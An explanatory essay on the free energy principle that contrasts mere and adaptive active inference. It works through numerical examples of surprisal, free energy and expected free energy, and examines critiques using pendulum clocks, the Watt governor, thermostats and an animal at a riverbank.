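# Mere and adaptive active inference, and degrees of self-evidencing

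## What it means to gather evidence for one's own existence

Mere active inference and adaptive active inference are terms from the literature on the free energy principle, a mathematical account of self-organisation that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed at University College London. According to the principle, anything that keeps its characteristic states while exchanging influences with its surroundings can be described as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Active inference is the behaviour of a system under that description. It lowers its free energy partly by adjusting its internal states to fit what reaches it from outside, and partly by acting on its surroundings.

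This description fits a brain or a bacterium, but it also fits a pair of pendulum clocks hanging from one beam. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) asked whether an account this broad could still explain anything about living things, and in answer they distinguished mere from adaptive active inference. A system engages in mere active inference if it minimises free energy only in the sense that everything with the right kind of boundary does. It engages in adaptive active inference if it selects among possible actions by modelling what each would lead to. Both are varieties of what the philosopher Jakob Hohwy named self-evidencing, which means behaving in ways that raise the evidence for the model that one embodies. Words such as "evidence", "surprise" and "belief" are statistical terms here and mean much less than they do in ordinary speech.

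### A boundary made of probabilities

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, sorts the variables that describe a system and its surroundings into four kinds, with a living cell as his standard example. External states are those of the world outside the cell, such as the concentration of a nutrient in the surrounding fluid. Sensory states are those of the cell's surface, which the surroundings affect directly. Internal states are those of the cell's interior. Active states are those through which the interior acts on the world, and Friston's example is the actin filaments, protein fibres under the membrane that help the cell move and change shape.

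The four kinds of state are defined by how they influence one another. External states affect internal states only through sensory states. Internal states affect active states, which affect external states, but internal states do not act directly on sensory states.

Sensory and active states together make up the Markov blanket. The term comes from the study of networks of probabilistic variables, where the blanket of a variable is the set of neighbours that screens it off from everything else in the network. In symbols:

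p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

Inside and outside are still related. A cell's metabolism rises and falls with the sugar around it, so measuring one allows a fair guess at the other. But someone who already knew the exact state of every receptor, pump and filament at the boundary would learn nothing more about the sugar by also measuring the interior. Kirchhoff and colleagues add that a blanket need not coincide with a membrane or a skin. Researchers disagree about whether blankets are real boundaries or only features of a modeller's description. On Friston's account, some things have no blanket, such as a candle flame, where the flow of gas destroys any pattern of interaction between molecules almost as soon as it forms.

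### Generative models, surprisal and evidence

External states affect internal states only through the blanket, so they are "hidden" causes of sensory states. Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of a spider that feels vibrations in its web, which a fly or something else could have caused. A generative model is a joint probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes. It combines the probability of each cause before any observation (the prior) with the probability of each observation given each cause (the likelihood).

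Suppose an animal's surroundings are either warm or cold, and the only thing it senses is whether it is shivering. Under its model, warm surroundings have a prior probability of 0.9 and cold surroundings 0.1. Shivering has a probability of 0.1 in the warm and 0.8 in the cold. The overall probability of shivering is then:

(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.17

Statisticians call this number the model evidence, which is the probability of the observation under the model, whatever its cause. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the model evidence, here −ln 0.17, or 1.77 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), so the lower the evidence, the higher the surprisal. Surprisal has nothing to do with feeling surprised, and it always depends on the model. If the priors were reversed, with cold at 0.9, the same shivering would have an evidence of 0.73 and a surprisal of only 0.31 nats.

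### Variational free energy

With two hidden states the evidence is a sum of two terms. With a realistic number of possible causes the sum becomes too large for anyone to compute, and this is why the theory works with free energy instead. Let q be the system's current beliefs, meaning a probability distribution over hidden states that its internal states encode. Variational free energy is the surprisal plus the divergence between q and the exact posterior, the posterior being the distribution that Bayes' rule gives once the observation is in:

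F = surprisal + divergence(q, posterior)

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprisal. Although the formula above includes surprisal, which was too hard to compute, free energy can be calculated without it. Free energy also equals the average of ln q(cause) − ln p(observation, cause) over the system's current beliefs, which depends only on those beliefs and the generative model.

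While the shivering animal's beliefs are still at the prior, 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold, its free energy is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.09) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.08), or 2.09 nats. Surprisal accounts for 1.77 of this and the divergence for 0.32. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for warm is 0.09/0.17, or 0.53. If the animal's beliefs move to the posterior, the divergence disappears and free energy falls to 1.77.

The animal already believes exactly what the evidence supports, so changing its beliefs further cannot lower its free energy. The free energy that remains is the surprisal of shivering, which is improbable under this model. The animal can reduce it only by acting to change what it observes. If it gets into shelter and stops shivering, its new observation has a probability of 0.83 and a surprisal of 0.19.

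| Situation | Belief in warm / cold | Surprisal | Divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shivering, beliefs still at the prior | 0.90 / 0.10 | 1.77 | 0.32 | 2.09 |
| Shivering, beliefs updated | 0.53 / 0.47 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| Shivering has stopped, beliefs not yet updated | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.19 | 1.07 | 1.26 |
| Shivering has stopped, beliefs updated | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

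Kirchhoff and colleagues associate changes in internal states with perception and changes in active states with action. They write that perception can reduce only the divergence and that action can change only the surprisal. The first claim is exact, but the second is slightly simplified, because a new observation also shifts the posterior. Beliefs that matched the old posterior no longer fit, and the divergence jumps to 1.07 until they are updated. The distinction still broadly holds, since an animal that could only revise its beliefs would stay at 1.77 nats for as long as it shivered.

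The animal in the example could have entered the shelter by accident, without foreseeing that it would help. To choose shelter over another remedy before trying either, it would need to score possible actions in advance, using a separate quantity called expected free energy.

### Why "self-evidencing"

Hohwy (2016), in *The self-evidencing brain*, took the term "self-evidencing" from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who applied it to explanations whose only available support includes the event they explain. For example, someone sees a footprint in the snow outside their window and concludes that a burglar has been about. The burglar explains the footprint, which is in turn the evidence for the burglar. This reasoning is circular but harmless, and people use it constantly. The circle becomes vicious only if someone doubts the footprint itself and suggests, say, that hoaxers made it,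 because the burglar hypothesis cannot then be used to defend the evidence on which it rests.

Hohwy sees the same circle in a brain that minimises prediction error. A model that accounts well for sensory input makes that input probable, and input that is probable under a model is evidence for the model. If the organism is itself that model, rather than simply having it, the input is also evidence for the organism's existence. Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of a fish, whose body one can treat as a model of the water it lives in because its build and physiology reflect the regularities of moving fluid.

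Kirchhoff and colleagues define a system's "evidence for its own existence" as a conditional probability, the probability of finding the system in a particular state, given the system in question. A core temperature of 37 °C is highly probable for a living human being, while one of 20 °C is very improbable. A body that holds itself at 37 °C gathers evidence for its own existence simply by staying in states that are probable for the kind of thing it is. *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) describes the same idea as a region of viable states, which differs between species. A human, for example, remains intact in conditions quite unlike those that suit a fish.

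The probability of a state given a kind of system differs from the probability that a system of that kind exists given the state. Bayes' rule connects the two, since a temperature reading of 37 °C favours "living human" over any rival hypothesis that makes the reading less likely, but the body does not make this comparison. Hohwy (2026), in *The self-evidencing agent*, explains that the "self" in "self-evidencing" refers primarily to a circle in which a model explains an observation and the observation becomes evidence for that same model. The word does not imply that the system is aware of itself.

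### Whatever persists

Friston extends this account beyond brains with an argument about persistence. If a system keeps returning to the same region of its possible states, the share of time it spends in each state eventually settles to a fixed value, a condition called ergodicity. These shares can be treated as probabilities, so states the system visits often have low surprisal by definition. The system's average motion has one component that climbs towards more probable states and another that circles at constant probability, which Friston likens to walking up a winding mountain path. External states do not act directly on internal or active states, but internal and active states still climb, on average, a slope whose shape depends on external states. An observer can therefore read the internal states as encoding beliefs about external states, and the climb as a reduction of free energy.

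Earlier versions of the argument started from free energy. They held that a system that failed to minimise it would disperse, so anything that exists must be minimising it. Friston thought this somewhat tautological and reversed the argument, starting from existence to conclude that "any system that exists will appear to minimize free energy". The word "appear" matters because the derivation establishes that the description fits but leaves open whether anything inside the system carries out an inference.

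Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, illustrates the idea with two drops in a cup of water, one of oil and one of ink. He imagines measuring the oil drop every three minutes until he has an accurate estimate of its diameter. Being able to estimate a diameter shows that the drop keeps returning to characteristic states. The ink drop can't be measured after three minutes, because random molecular motion has spread it through the water. Entropy, the long-run average of surprisal, measures how widely a system's states spread. It stays low for the oil but not for the ink, which disperses.

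Friston writes that every system that revisits its states in this way is self-evidencing, and that such systems resist disorder and are, in short, living. The example he gives next, a drop of oil, counts against calling them all living, because it revisits its states but is not alive. It doesn't have to do anything to persist, since oil and water separate spontaneously. Friston grants that a drop of oil is not very interesting and moves on to a person who gets up, brushes their teeth and goes to work each morning, but his definition of self-evidencing applies unchanged to both.

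A pebble raises the same difficulty. In van Es and Kirchhoff's example, pressure and temperature at its surface are sensory states, the release of heat into the environment is an active state, and the minerals within are internal states. By the reasoning above, the pebble then minimises free energy and performs approximate Bayesian inference. In some respects it fits the mathematics better than an animal does, because it changes little, whereas an organism only approximates a steady state over limited periods. A butterfly leaving its cocoon, for example, has changed enormously. According to MIT Learn's summary (2026), the philosopher Kathryn Nave goes further in *A Drive to Survive* (2025), arguing that living things are inherently unstable and that a framework built on maintaining stability is inadequate to explain them.

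One reply appeals to physics. van Es and Kirchhoff recall that Friston and Stephan, in 2007, distinguished a plant from a stone by noting that the plant exchanges matter and energy with its environment far from equilibrium, while the stone is largely at equilibrium. The difference is real, although stones also absorb and release heat. But it concerns how the two things persist, and the definition of self-evidencing requires only that they persist.

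Hohwy accepts that self-evidencing is this broad. On his view, it follows from what it is for a self-organising thing to exist, so it is not a trait that some creatures evolved and others lack. As it stands, the term applies equally to the oil drop in the cup and to the person who measures it every three minutes. In *Conscious self-evidencing*, Hohwy (2022) concludes that if conscious and non-conscious systems both self-evidence, the difference between them must lie in how they do so. The same holds for agency and for life.

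## Mere active inference in pendulums, governors and thermostats

The usual example of mere active inference is a pair of pendulum clocks hanging from a beam that can move slightly. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens noticed in the seventeenth century that such clocks fall into a common rhythm. Each swing pushes the beam, the beam nudges the other pendulum, and eventually the two keep time together. Clamping the beam makes them drift out of time again.

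Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that each clock in a pair infers the other's motion. They chose this example because few people would call a pair of clocks autonomous.

### How the clocks come to "infer" each other

Their argument has four steps:

1. The clocks affect each other only through the beam. The beam is therefore a Markov blanket between them, and for anyone who knows how the beam is moving, the motions of the two clocks are statistically independent.
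2. Clocks that have synchronised share a great deal of information.
3. Someone who knew the state of one clock could therefore infer the state of the other.
4. The internal states of one clock are the external states of the other. So each clock infers the state of its surroundings, and each is a generative model of the other.

Kirchhoff and colleagues fit the clocks to the fourfold division of states by treating position as an active state and velocity as a sensory state. They acknowledge that they are using "active" and "sensory" in an extremely broad sense.

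The information the pendulums share can be measured as mutual information, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Suppose each pendulum spends half its time on the left, and the synchronised pendulums are on opposite sides 95% of the time. Looking at the first pendulum would then raise an observer's chance of correctly guessing the second one's side from 50% to 95%. The mutual information is 0.49 nats, compared with a maximum of 0.69 if the pendulums were always on opposite sides, and zero if the clocks hung from separate walls and kept time independently.

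All influence between the clocks passes through the beam, but this does not guarantee that the beam is a Markov blanket, which is defined by probabilities rather than causes. Huygens's clocks settled into swinging in opposite directions, so their pushes largely cancelled and the beam hardly moved. Someone who knew only the beam's position and speed couldn't tell which side either pendulum was on, but could still work out where one pendulum was by looking at the other. At such a moment the beam does not screen the clocks off from each other.

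A larger problem is that even if someone could infer one clock's state from the other's, it wouldn't follow that the other clock infers it. Mutual information is symmetric, so two variables carry equal information about each other. A thermometer, for example, shares information with the air in the room. If sharing information amounted to inferring, the air would infer the thermometer's state exactly as well as the thermometer infers the air's.

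Two thermometers in the same room show the difficulty even more clearly. Nobody would conclude that they are inferring each other, yet anyone who reads one can predict what the other shows, even though neither noticeably affects the other. The air also separates them better than the beam separates the clocks, because someone who already knew the air temperature would learn almost nothing about one thermometer by reading the other.

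A defender could reply that the clocks, unlike the thermometers, influence each other, which is indeed why they synchronise. But Kirchhoff and colleagues rest their case on mutual information, which does not distinguish mutual influence from a shared cause. Requiring mutual influence as well would exclude the thermometers, but the clocks would still be just two objects pushing each other. A person who infers one clock's position from the other's needs to know how the two positions are related, but the clocks can swing without that knowledge.

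Kiverstein and Kirchhoff, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, later put the point in similar terms with Froese in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022). They write that mere active inference allows one to describe pendulums as inferring each other's hidden states, but that "this is only a description". They also regard it as uncontroversial that a statistical correlation does not make a system's states meaningful for that system. They do not think the free energy principle is only a modelling device, and they hope to use it to capture real properties of agents, but they make no such claim about the pendulum clocks.

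### A generative model for the Watt governor

Kirchhoff and colleagues call each clock a generative model but don't write the model down. In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) write down a generative model for the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed.

The engine turns an upright spindle from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls rise outwards, and a linkage from the arms begins to close the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to question whether intelligent control requires internal representations. Ordinary mechanics describes the whole process, in which the arms, valve and engine act on one another continuously, without separate steps for measuring the speed, computing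 a correction and carrying it out.

Baltieri and colleagues treat the governor as if it were an agent whose only observation is the angle of its own arms. Its generative model has two equations:

angle = x + observation noise

rate of change of x = −α(x − target angle) + process noise

Here x is a hidden state of the engine, and α sets how quickly the model expects x to return to the target. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the free energy is approximately:

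F ≈ ½[π₁(angle − μ)² + π₂(μ′ + α(μ − target angle))² − ln(π₁π₂)]

μ is the governor's "estimate" of x, and μ′ is its estimate of how fast x is changing. The two values of π are precisions, the inverse variances of the observation noise and the process noise. Free energy is high if the estimate disagrees with the observed angle or with the dynamics the model assigns to x.

Baltieri and colleagues turn this model into the governor with two assumptions. First, they make α very large, so the estimate jumps to the target and stays there whatever the arms' angle. The only free energy left to reduce then comes from the gap between the actual angle and the target, which action closes at a rate proportional to the gap's size. Second, they set the remaining constants to match the physical ones. For example, they make the observation precision inversely proportional to the flywheel's moment of inertia,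 which measures how strongly the wheel resists a change of speed. The result is the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium.

The derivation shows that free energy minimisation can reproduce the machine's behaviour, but it does so by removing nearly everything that would make the behaviour look like inference. The governor's estimate never leaves the target, so it does not adjust any beliefs to fit the evidence. With a small α, the same model would passively estimate the hidden causes of its observations and take no action.

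The target is also an odd sort of expectation, because it depends on a load from outside. It is the angle at which the engine balances its load, so if a factory connects more machinery to the engine, the angle that the governor supposedly "expects" and prefers goes down.

Baltieri and colleagues themselves conclude that it is a category mistake to look for the generative model inside the governor, because the noise terms express the uncertainty of the scientist describing the machine, who also chose the size of α. They compare the case with Coulomb's law, which a physicist can use to calculate the force between two electrons from the distance between them. It would be strange to say that each electron measures the distance, works out the force and then applies it.

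In a footnote, they add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment, with the engine acting to control what it observes of the governor. The room and the thermometer have the same symmetry. They suggest that a principled account of agency might look for an asymmetry in how an agent and its environment interact, but leave this for later work. They still think the formalism is useful as a common mathematical language for control theory, cybernetics and the physics of systems far from equilibrium.

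### An ordinary thermostat

Once the estimate is fixed at the target, the governor's free energy is a constant plus half the precision times the squared distance from the target. The same formula fits a thermostat. Suppose the preferred temperature is 20 °C, and the preference takes the form of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The surprisal of a reading is then:

surprisal = constant + (reading − 20)² / (2 × 1²)

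Surprisal is lowest at a reading of 20 °C and 4.5 nats higher at 17 °C. If the heater warms the room to 19 °C, the excess falls to 0.5 nats. Only differences in surprisal are meaningful, because the constant depends on whether temperature is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

An old-fashioned thermostat works using only a metal coil and a switch. The coil bends as it cools, and below a certain temperature it closes the switch, which turns on the heater. The table shows the excess cost of several readings for the standard deviation of 1 °C and for a larger one of 2 °C.

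| Reading | Excess cost, standard deviation 1 °C | Excess cost, standard deviation 2 °C | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 °C | 4.50 nats | 1.13 nats | on |
| 18 °C | 2.00 nats | 0.50 nats | on |
| 19 °C | 0.50 nats | 0.13 nats | on |
| 20 °C | 0 | 0 | off |

Doubling the standard deviation divides every penalty by four but doesn't affect the switch. Nothing in the coil corresponds to the width of the preference, so an observer has to supply it. The observer might estimate it from a long record of the room's temperature, in the spirit of Friston's argument about persistence. The estimate would then describe the room, the weather, the heater and the thermostat together.

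The switch also lowers the cost without predicting that it will. If an electrician mistakenly wired the same coil to an air conditioner, a reading of 17 °C would turn on the cooling. When the room dropped to 16 °C, the excess cost would rise from 4.5 to 8 nats, but the coil would still keep the switch closed. In a correctly wired house with a window open in January, the heater may run all night without warming the room. The thermostat works because its installer correctly predicted that heating would raise the temperature. Friston and colleagues later called such behaviour "reactive".

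In the language of active inference, one can still say that the thermostat "predicts" a room at 20 °C and that the heater makes the prediction come true. The online essay *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* rejects this description because it is easier to think of a feedback control system simply as a feedback control system. This seems right for a thermostat. An engineer can work out what the room will do from the switch's closing temperature, the heater's power and the room's rate of heat loss. The word "prediction" adds nothing to that calculation and suggests a forecast that the thermostat never makes.

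### The charge that the description fits anything

Clocks, governors and thermostats all fit the formalism, which raises the suspicion that fitting it means very little. Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) generalise this criticism in *The Markov Blanket Trick*, arguing that the free energy principle is just a way of extending Bayesian inference to every domain using the Markov blanket formalism. They call this extension the Markov blanket trick. Once a theorist has drawn a blanket around something, whether a brain or a clock, the influences that cross it are called "sensory states", whatever lies inside is called a set of "beliefs", and the thing can then be described as making inferences.

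They also object that active inference presupposes successful perception and action when it ought to explain them. The clocks and the thermostat support this objection. The mechanics of the beam explains why the clocks synchronise, and their motions share enough information for anyone to call them models of each other only after they have synchronised. The thermostat's "action" succeeds only because somebody connected it to a heater.

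A principle can apply widely and still be informative. Conservation of energy applies to both stones and birds, but it rules out perpetual motion machines. The free energy principle rules out much less. A biologist who learns that a particular system fits the principle's description learns only that the system persists, which the biologist already knew.

*One person's modus ponens* (2022), a comment on the paper by Raja and colleagues, defends the principle. It accepts that their argument is valid but disputes one of its premises, and appeals to later work on the principle. Kiverstein and colleagues, who also defend the principle, consider its generality an advantage because it lets a single formalism represent both simple systems and agents.

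Kirchhoff and colleagues had drawn the distinction between mere and adaptive active inference in 2018 to meet this same worry. They grant that minimising free energy does not make a system autonomous, and require in addition that it select its actions by their expected consequences. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of triviality, because a thermostat clearly fails the condition. But the selection of actions now explains autonomy, and the part of the theory that applies to everything supplies only the language for stating that explanation. The reply also depends on there being a good reason to class the clocks separately from organisms.

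### Whether the clocks are trapped in the present

Kirchhoff and colleagues' first reason is that the clocks form a Markov chain over time. In a Markov chain, each state depends on the one immediately before it, and earlier states don't help predict the next once the present state is known. Influence runs in one direction, with no loops. They conclude that such a system is "enslaved" by its here and now, cannot modulate its relation to the world and is therefore not autonomous. Biological systems, by contrast, show dependencies over many time scales.

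Whether something forms a Markov chain depends on what its state includes. A pendulum's position alone is not enough, because at the bottom of its swing the pendulum may be moving left or right, and someone who knows only its current position needs an earlier one to tell which. Once the state includes velocity, the earlier position adds no information, and the chain is Markovian.

An animal can be treated the same way. Suppose a rat found food in the left arm of a maze yesterday and turns left today. Yesterday's meal helps to predict the turn if the rat's state consists only of what it currently sees. But if its state includes the changes that the meal left in its brain, a complete description of the rat and its surroundings this morning already contains everything about yesterday that matters for predicting the turn. The free energy literature usually models organisms this way, as systems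 whose next movement depends on their present state plus random fluctuations.

One-way influence does not separate the two cases either. At any given time, the clocks influence each other in both directions through the beam. Only the succession of their states over time runs one way, and the same is true of any organism, since causes come before their effects.

Other researchers have used a version of the argument against the free energy principle itself. According to Kiverstein and colleagues, these critics hold that organisms have histories full of unpredictable transitions, such as metamorphosis, while a system that returns to a steady state retains no trace of its history. Kiverstein and colleagues respond that adaptive systems may keep moving in and out of coordination without ever settling, and would then learn in a way that depends on their past. They concede that, as far as they know,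 nobody has yet built formal models of this. However, they also say that a history of interaction becomes "sedimented" in the organism's biological organisation. If so, the past acts through traces that are part of the organism's present state. The critics may still be right that steady-state mathematics describes development badly, but that would not show that a complete description of the present state leaves something out.

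Kirchhoff and colleagues also argue from homeostasis that biological systems must have a generative model with temporal depth, one that reaches into the future, because they monitor and react to disturbances that threaten their vital variables. But a thermostat monitors a variable, reacts when the variable drifts too far, and changes its surroundings by warming the room, all without a model of the future. Neither homeostasis nor the ability to change one's surroundings is therefore enough to establish that an organism plans.

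Kirchhoff and colleagues give a better reason later in the same paper, where they locate autonomy in systems whose actions depend on internal states that encode beliefs about the consequences of action. They illustrate this by imagining pendulums that could jump from beam to beam. A pendulum engaged in adaptive active inference would look for beams whose tiny movements revealed other pendulums, and its generative model would have to include those pendulums. Once it found a suitable beam, it would try to synchronise with them and stay there. Kirchhoff and colleagues liken this to the sea squirt, which "eats its own brain" once it has attached itself to the right spot. On their view, adaptive systems strive for mere active inference, in a world so predictable that no further choices are necessary, and a single creature can pass from one kind of active inference to the other during its life.

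The jumping pendulum could be just as Markovian as a real one. Its complete present state would fix the probabilities of what it did next, and its past would matter only through the traces left in that state. It would differ from a real pendulum in that part of its state would vary with what it could expect to find on a beam it had not yet tried, and its next jump would depend on that part. A real pendulum's state is its position and velocity, neither of which concerns any other beam. Similarly, the present state of a thermostat at 17 °C is the bend of its coil. A heating controller that plans would also hold estimates of how warm the room would be in an hour with the heater on and with it off.

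## Adaptive active inference and the choice between possible actions

In their full definition, Kirchhoff and colleagues describe an adaptive system as one that uses a generative model extending into the future to select the action with the least expected free energy. They also describe adaptive active inference more briefly as the capacity to infer the results of future actions from past engagement with the world.

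The shorter description is too weak. A chess program that worked out the consequences of every legal move and then played one at random would have the required capacity, even though its predictions had no effect on its moves. The longer definition excludes this program because it requires the action to depend on the predictions. Kirchhoff (2018), in *Hierarchical Markov blankets and adaptive active inference*, puts the requirement in terms of counterfactuals, writing that a system limited to mere active inference cannot sample the outcomes of actions it might take but has not taken.

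### Choosing at the riverbank

The main illustration in the 2018 paper is a land animal near the bank of a river. On one side of the bank the animal stays intact and on the other it drowns, and it can't observe what would happen in the water without going in. Kirchhoff and colleagues attach no numbers to the scene, but invented ones show how the selection would work. Suppose the animal can either walk along the edge or stay back from it. Active inference calls each of these candidate courses of action a policy, and the choice between them takes four steps:

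1. **Infer the present state.** From the feel of the ground, the animal arrives at a belief of 0.25 that the bank is soft and 0.75 that it is firm.
2. **Roll each policy forward.** Under the animal's model, walking the edge of a soft bank ends in the water half the time, and walking the edge of a firm one ends there one time in ten. The predicted probability of getting wet is (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.75 × 0.1), or 0.2. For staying back it is 0.01, whatever the bank is like.
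3. **Score each policy** by its expected free energy.
4. **Choose,** with better scores making a policy more likely.

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, write the score as a sum of two terms:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes that the model predicts under a policy and the outcomes that the system prefers. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about observations that would remain even for someone who knew the hidden state. Preferences take the form of probabilities, so an animal that prefers to stay dry has a model in which dry outcomes are very probable for it, say 0.99 against 0.01 for wet ones. The risk of walking the edge is then:

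0.8 × ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.01) = 0.43 nats

The risk of staying back is zero, because the predicted outcomes match the preferred ones exactly. If the animal can always tell whether it is wet, neither policy has any ambiguity, so staying back scores 0 and the other policy scores 0.43.

Active inference normally turns scores into a choice with the softmax rule, which makes the probability of a policy proportional to exp(−precision × expected free energy). *On Predictive Planning and Counterfactual Learning in Active Inference* (Paul, Isomura and Razi, 2024) treats precision as a setting that makes an agent more or less confident in its selection. Raising precision from 1 to 4 increases the probability that the animal stays back from 0.61 to 0.85, even though the river and the animal's beliefs are unchanged.

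Most policies run over several steps, and a policy's score is the sum of its scores at each step, as far ahead as the model predicts. The number of policies grows quickly with the number of steps, so an animal with four possible moves has more than a million sequences of ten moves to compare. Paul and colleagues therefore use dynamic programming, which avoids evaluating every sequence separately. Kirchhoff and colleagues associate adaptive active inference with hierarchical models, which have several layers and cover longer stretches of time, but comparing two ways past a river does not require a hierarchy.

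### Fog, haze and the value of information

Ambiguity matters when the animal can see more under some policies than under others. Suppose the animal is equally likely to get soaked on either of two routes home, and on each the path ahead is equally likely to bend left or right. On one route, a gap in the trees shows which way the path bends. The other route is in fog, and the gap seems to be on the left or right at random, regardless of which way the path bends. The animal has no preference about which side it sees the gap on.

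The exact cue leaves no uncertainty about what the animal will see once the direction of the path is given, so its ambiguity is zero. The random cue has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whichever direction the path takes. The fog therefore adds 0.69 nats to the expected free energy, and at a precision of 1 the animal takes the clear route two-thirds of the time.

The same score has a second form:

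expected free energy = preference cost − information gain

The preference cost is the average surprisal of the predicted outcomes, measured against the preferred ones. The information gain is how much the animal can expect its observations to shift its beliefs about hidden states. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that the two forms are equal, and they are equal in the river examples. The figures for the three routes include only what the animal sees of the gap.

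| Policy | Risk | Ambiguity | Preference cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk along the edge | 0.43 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Stay back | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Route with an exact cue | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Route in fog, random cue | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Route in haze, gap always seems to be on the left | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

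Walking the edge is more informative than staying back because the animal is less sure how it will turn out. It still scores worse because its expected outcomes match the animal's preferences less well, and this outweighs the extra information.

The haze example shows that a view can have low ambiguity without being informative. A view that never changes is as useless as a random one, but its ambiguity is zero because there is no uncertainty about what the animal will see. The penalty appears as risk instead, because the animal expects only one view while its preferences are spread evenly over two. The formula also assigns the clear route 0.69 nats of information whether or not the animal can use it.

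Kirchhoff and colleagues begin with an animal that has no beliefs about what being in water is like. They say a river attracts it because going in would settle the question. The animal would learn about its own model as well as about the current state of the world. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) gives a form of expected free energy that separates the two into "salience" (information about hidden states) and "novelty" (information about the model's parameters).

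An inexperienced animal would take chances even without the novelty term. If its preferences are flat, with 0.5 for wet and 0.5 for dry, walking the edge has a risk of 0.19 nats and staying back has a risk of 0.64. It then walks the edge with a probability of 0.61, about as often as the cautious animal stays away.

### Does staying alive require a model of the future?

Kirchhoff and colleagues use the riverbank to argue that adaptive active inference is necessary for survival. Their argument runs roughly like this:

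1. To stay alive, an organism must not cross certain boundaries, such as a riverbank for an animal that cannot swim.
2. Near such a boundary, some of the movements open to the organism lead across it and others do not.
3. The organism must therefore infer what its possible movements would lead to, and select among them accordingly.
4. It cannot observe the result of a movement before making it, so it can infer the result only with a generative model of the future.
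5. Any organism that stays alive therefore has such a model.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, and premise 4 is right, since the consequences of an action come after it. Premise 3 is the problem. The animal must keep out of the water, but that doesn't mean it must work out what would happen if it fell in.

Suppose a second animal has inherited an aversion to the sound of running water. When it hears a river, it turns round without comparing policies. With the probabilities above, it gets wet on 1% of its visits. The planning animal sometimes walks the edge, so it gets wet on about 8.5% of its visits at a precision of 1 and 3.9% at a precision of 4. At best, it could match the second animal by always taking the policy with the better score.

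Kirchhoff and colleagues explain the aversion to water by natural selection. An inexperienced animal enters the river and drowns. With "a bit of natural selection", others of its kind come to have the prior belief that "creatures like me are not found in water", and a few generations later they keep a safe distance. The drowned animal passes nothing on, but animals that happened to shy away from water left more offspring. This explains their descendants' behaviour equally well whether the descendants inherited a preference used in planning or a reflex that turns them round. Friston himself holds that natural selection minimises surprise but not expected surprise, because it selects among competing organisms in the here and now. Selection could still produce an animal that looks ahead, but the story gives no reason to think that it must.

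The 2018 definition was supposed to require more than the sense of "belief" in which the Watt governor has beliefs about the angle of its arms. The reflex itself could be called a prior belief about how creatures of this kind behave, but only in that same sense.

Planning does have an advantage when circumstances vary. If a forest fire drives animals towards a river, one that always turns away from water may burn, while one that plans may find that crossing at a shallow ford is less risky. In simulations, Paul and colleagues compared an agent that planned by expected free energy with one that learned a mapping from states to actions without planning. The non-planning agent was better at balancing a pole on a moving cart, a task that calls for quick reactions. In a maze with 900 positions and a shortest route of 47 steps, the planner learned its way within about ten attempts, and the other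 agent took longer. Planning required less experience but more computation. Learning from few attempts is valuable to an organism that may get only one chance at a river, but natural selection among its ancestors can make up for the experience it lacks.

The survival argument therefore gives a reason to expect planning in animals whose surroundings change in ways natural selection has not prepared them for, but it does not show that every living thing plans. Kirchhoff is more careful in his own commentary, calling the ability to sample counterfactual outcomes "arguably" an essential feature of life as we know it.

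### Can a system exist without minimising expected surprise?

Friston argues that a system with a model that reaches into the future will select the actions that minimise the surprise it expects to follow. His proof, by *reductio ad absurdum*, is that systems that select actions which do not minimise surprise cannot exist, because existence entails minimising surprise.

This claim can't apply to everything that exists without contradicting Friston's own examples, since he thinks viruses lack a model of this kind. It has to be about systems that already plan, so it can't show that a system must plan in order to exist.

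Even for planners, the argument moves from a premise about surprise to a conclusion about expected surprise, and the two differ whenever the model is wrong. Suppose an animal's model gives the ice on a frozen river a 0.99 chance of holding when the true chance is 0.5. Crossing has a risk of zero under the model, so the animal could minimise expected surprise perfectly and still drown half the time. Another animal might act against a forecast that was far too pessimistic and come to no harm. Survival depends on whether the ice holds, and an animal's expectations matter only to the extent that they are accurate.

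Existence, in Friston's sense, also depends on averages over a long time, so a climber who knowingly takes one terrible risk and survives still exists. The argument does support the weaker claim that a system with a reasonably accurate model probably won't last long if it habitually chooses the actions that are worst for it according to that model.

### Whether expected free energy follows from the principle

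Kirchhoff and colleagues make the related assumption that an organism's only self-consistent prior belief is that its actions minimise expected free energy. *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* (2024) makes the same case. The reasoning is that all of a system's states, including those that determine its policies, change to minimise free energy. A system that expected to choose policies on some other basis would have a false belief about itself, so it must expect to choose policies that minimise free energy in the future.

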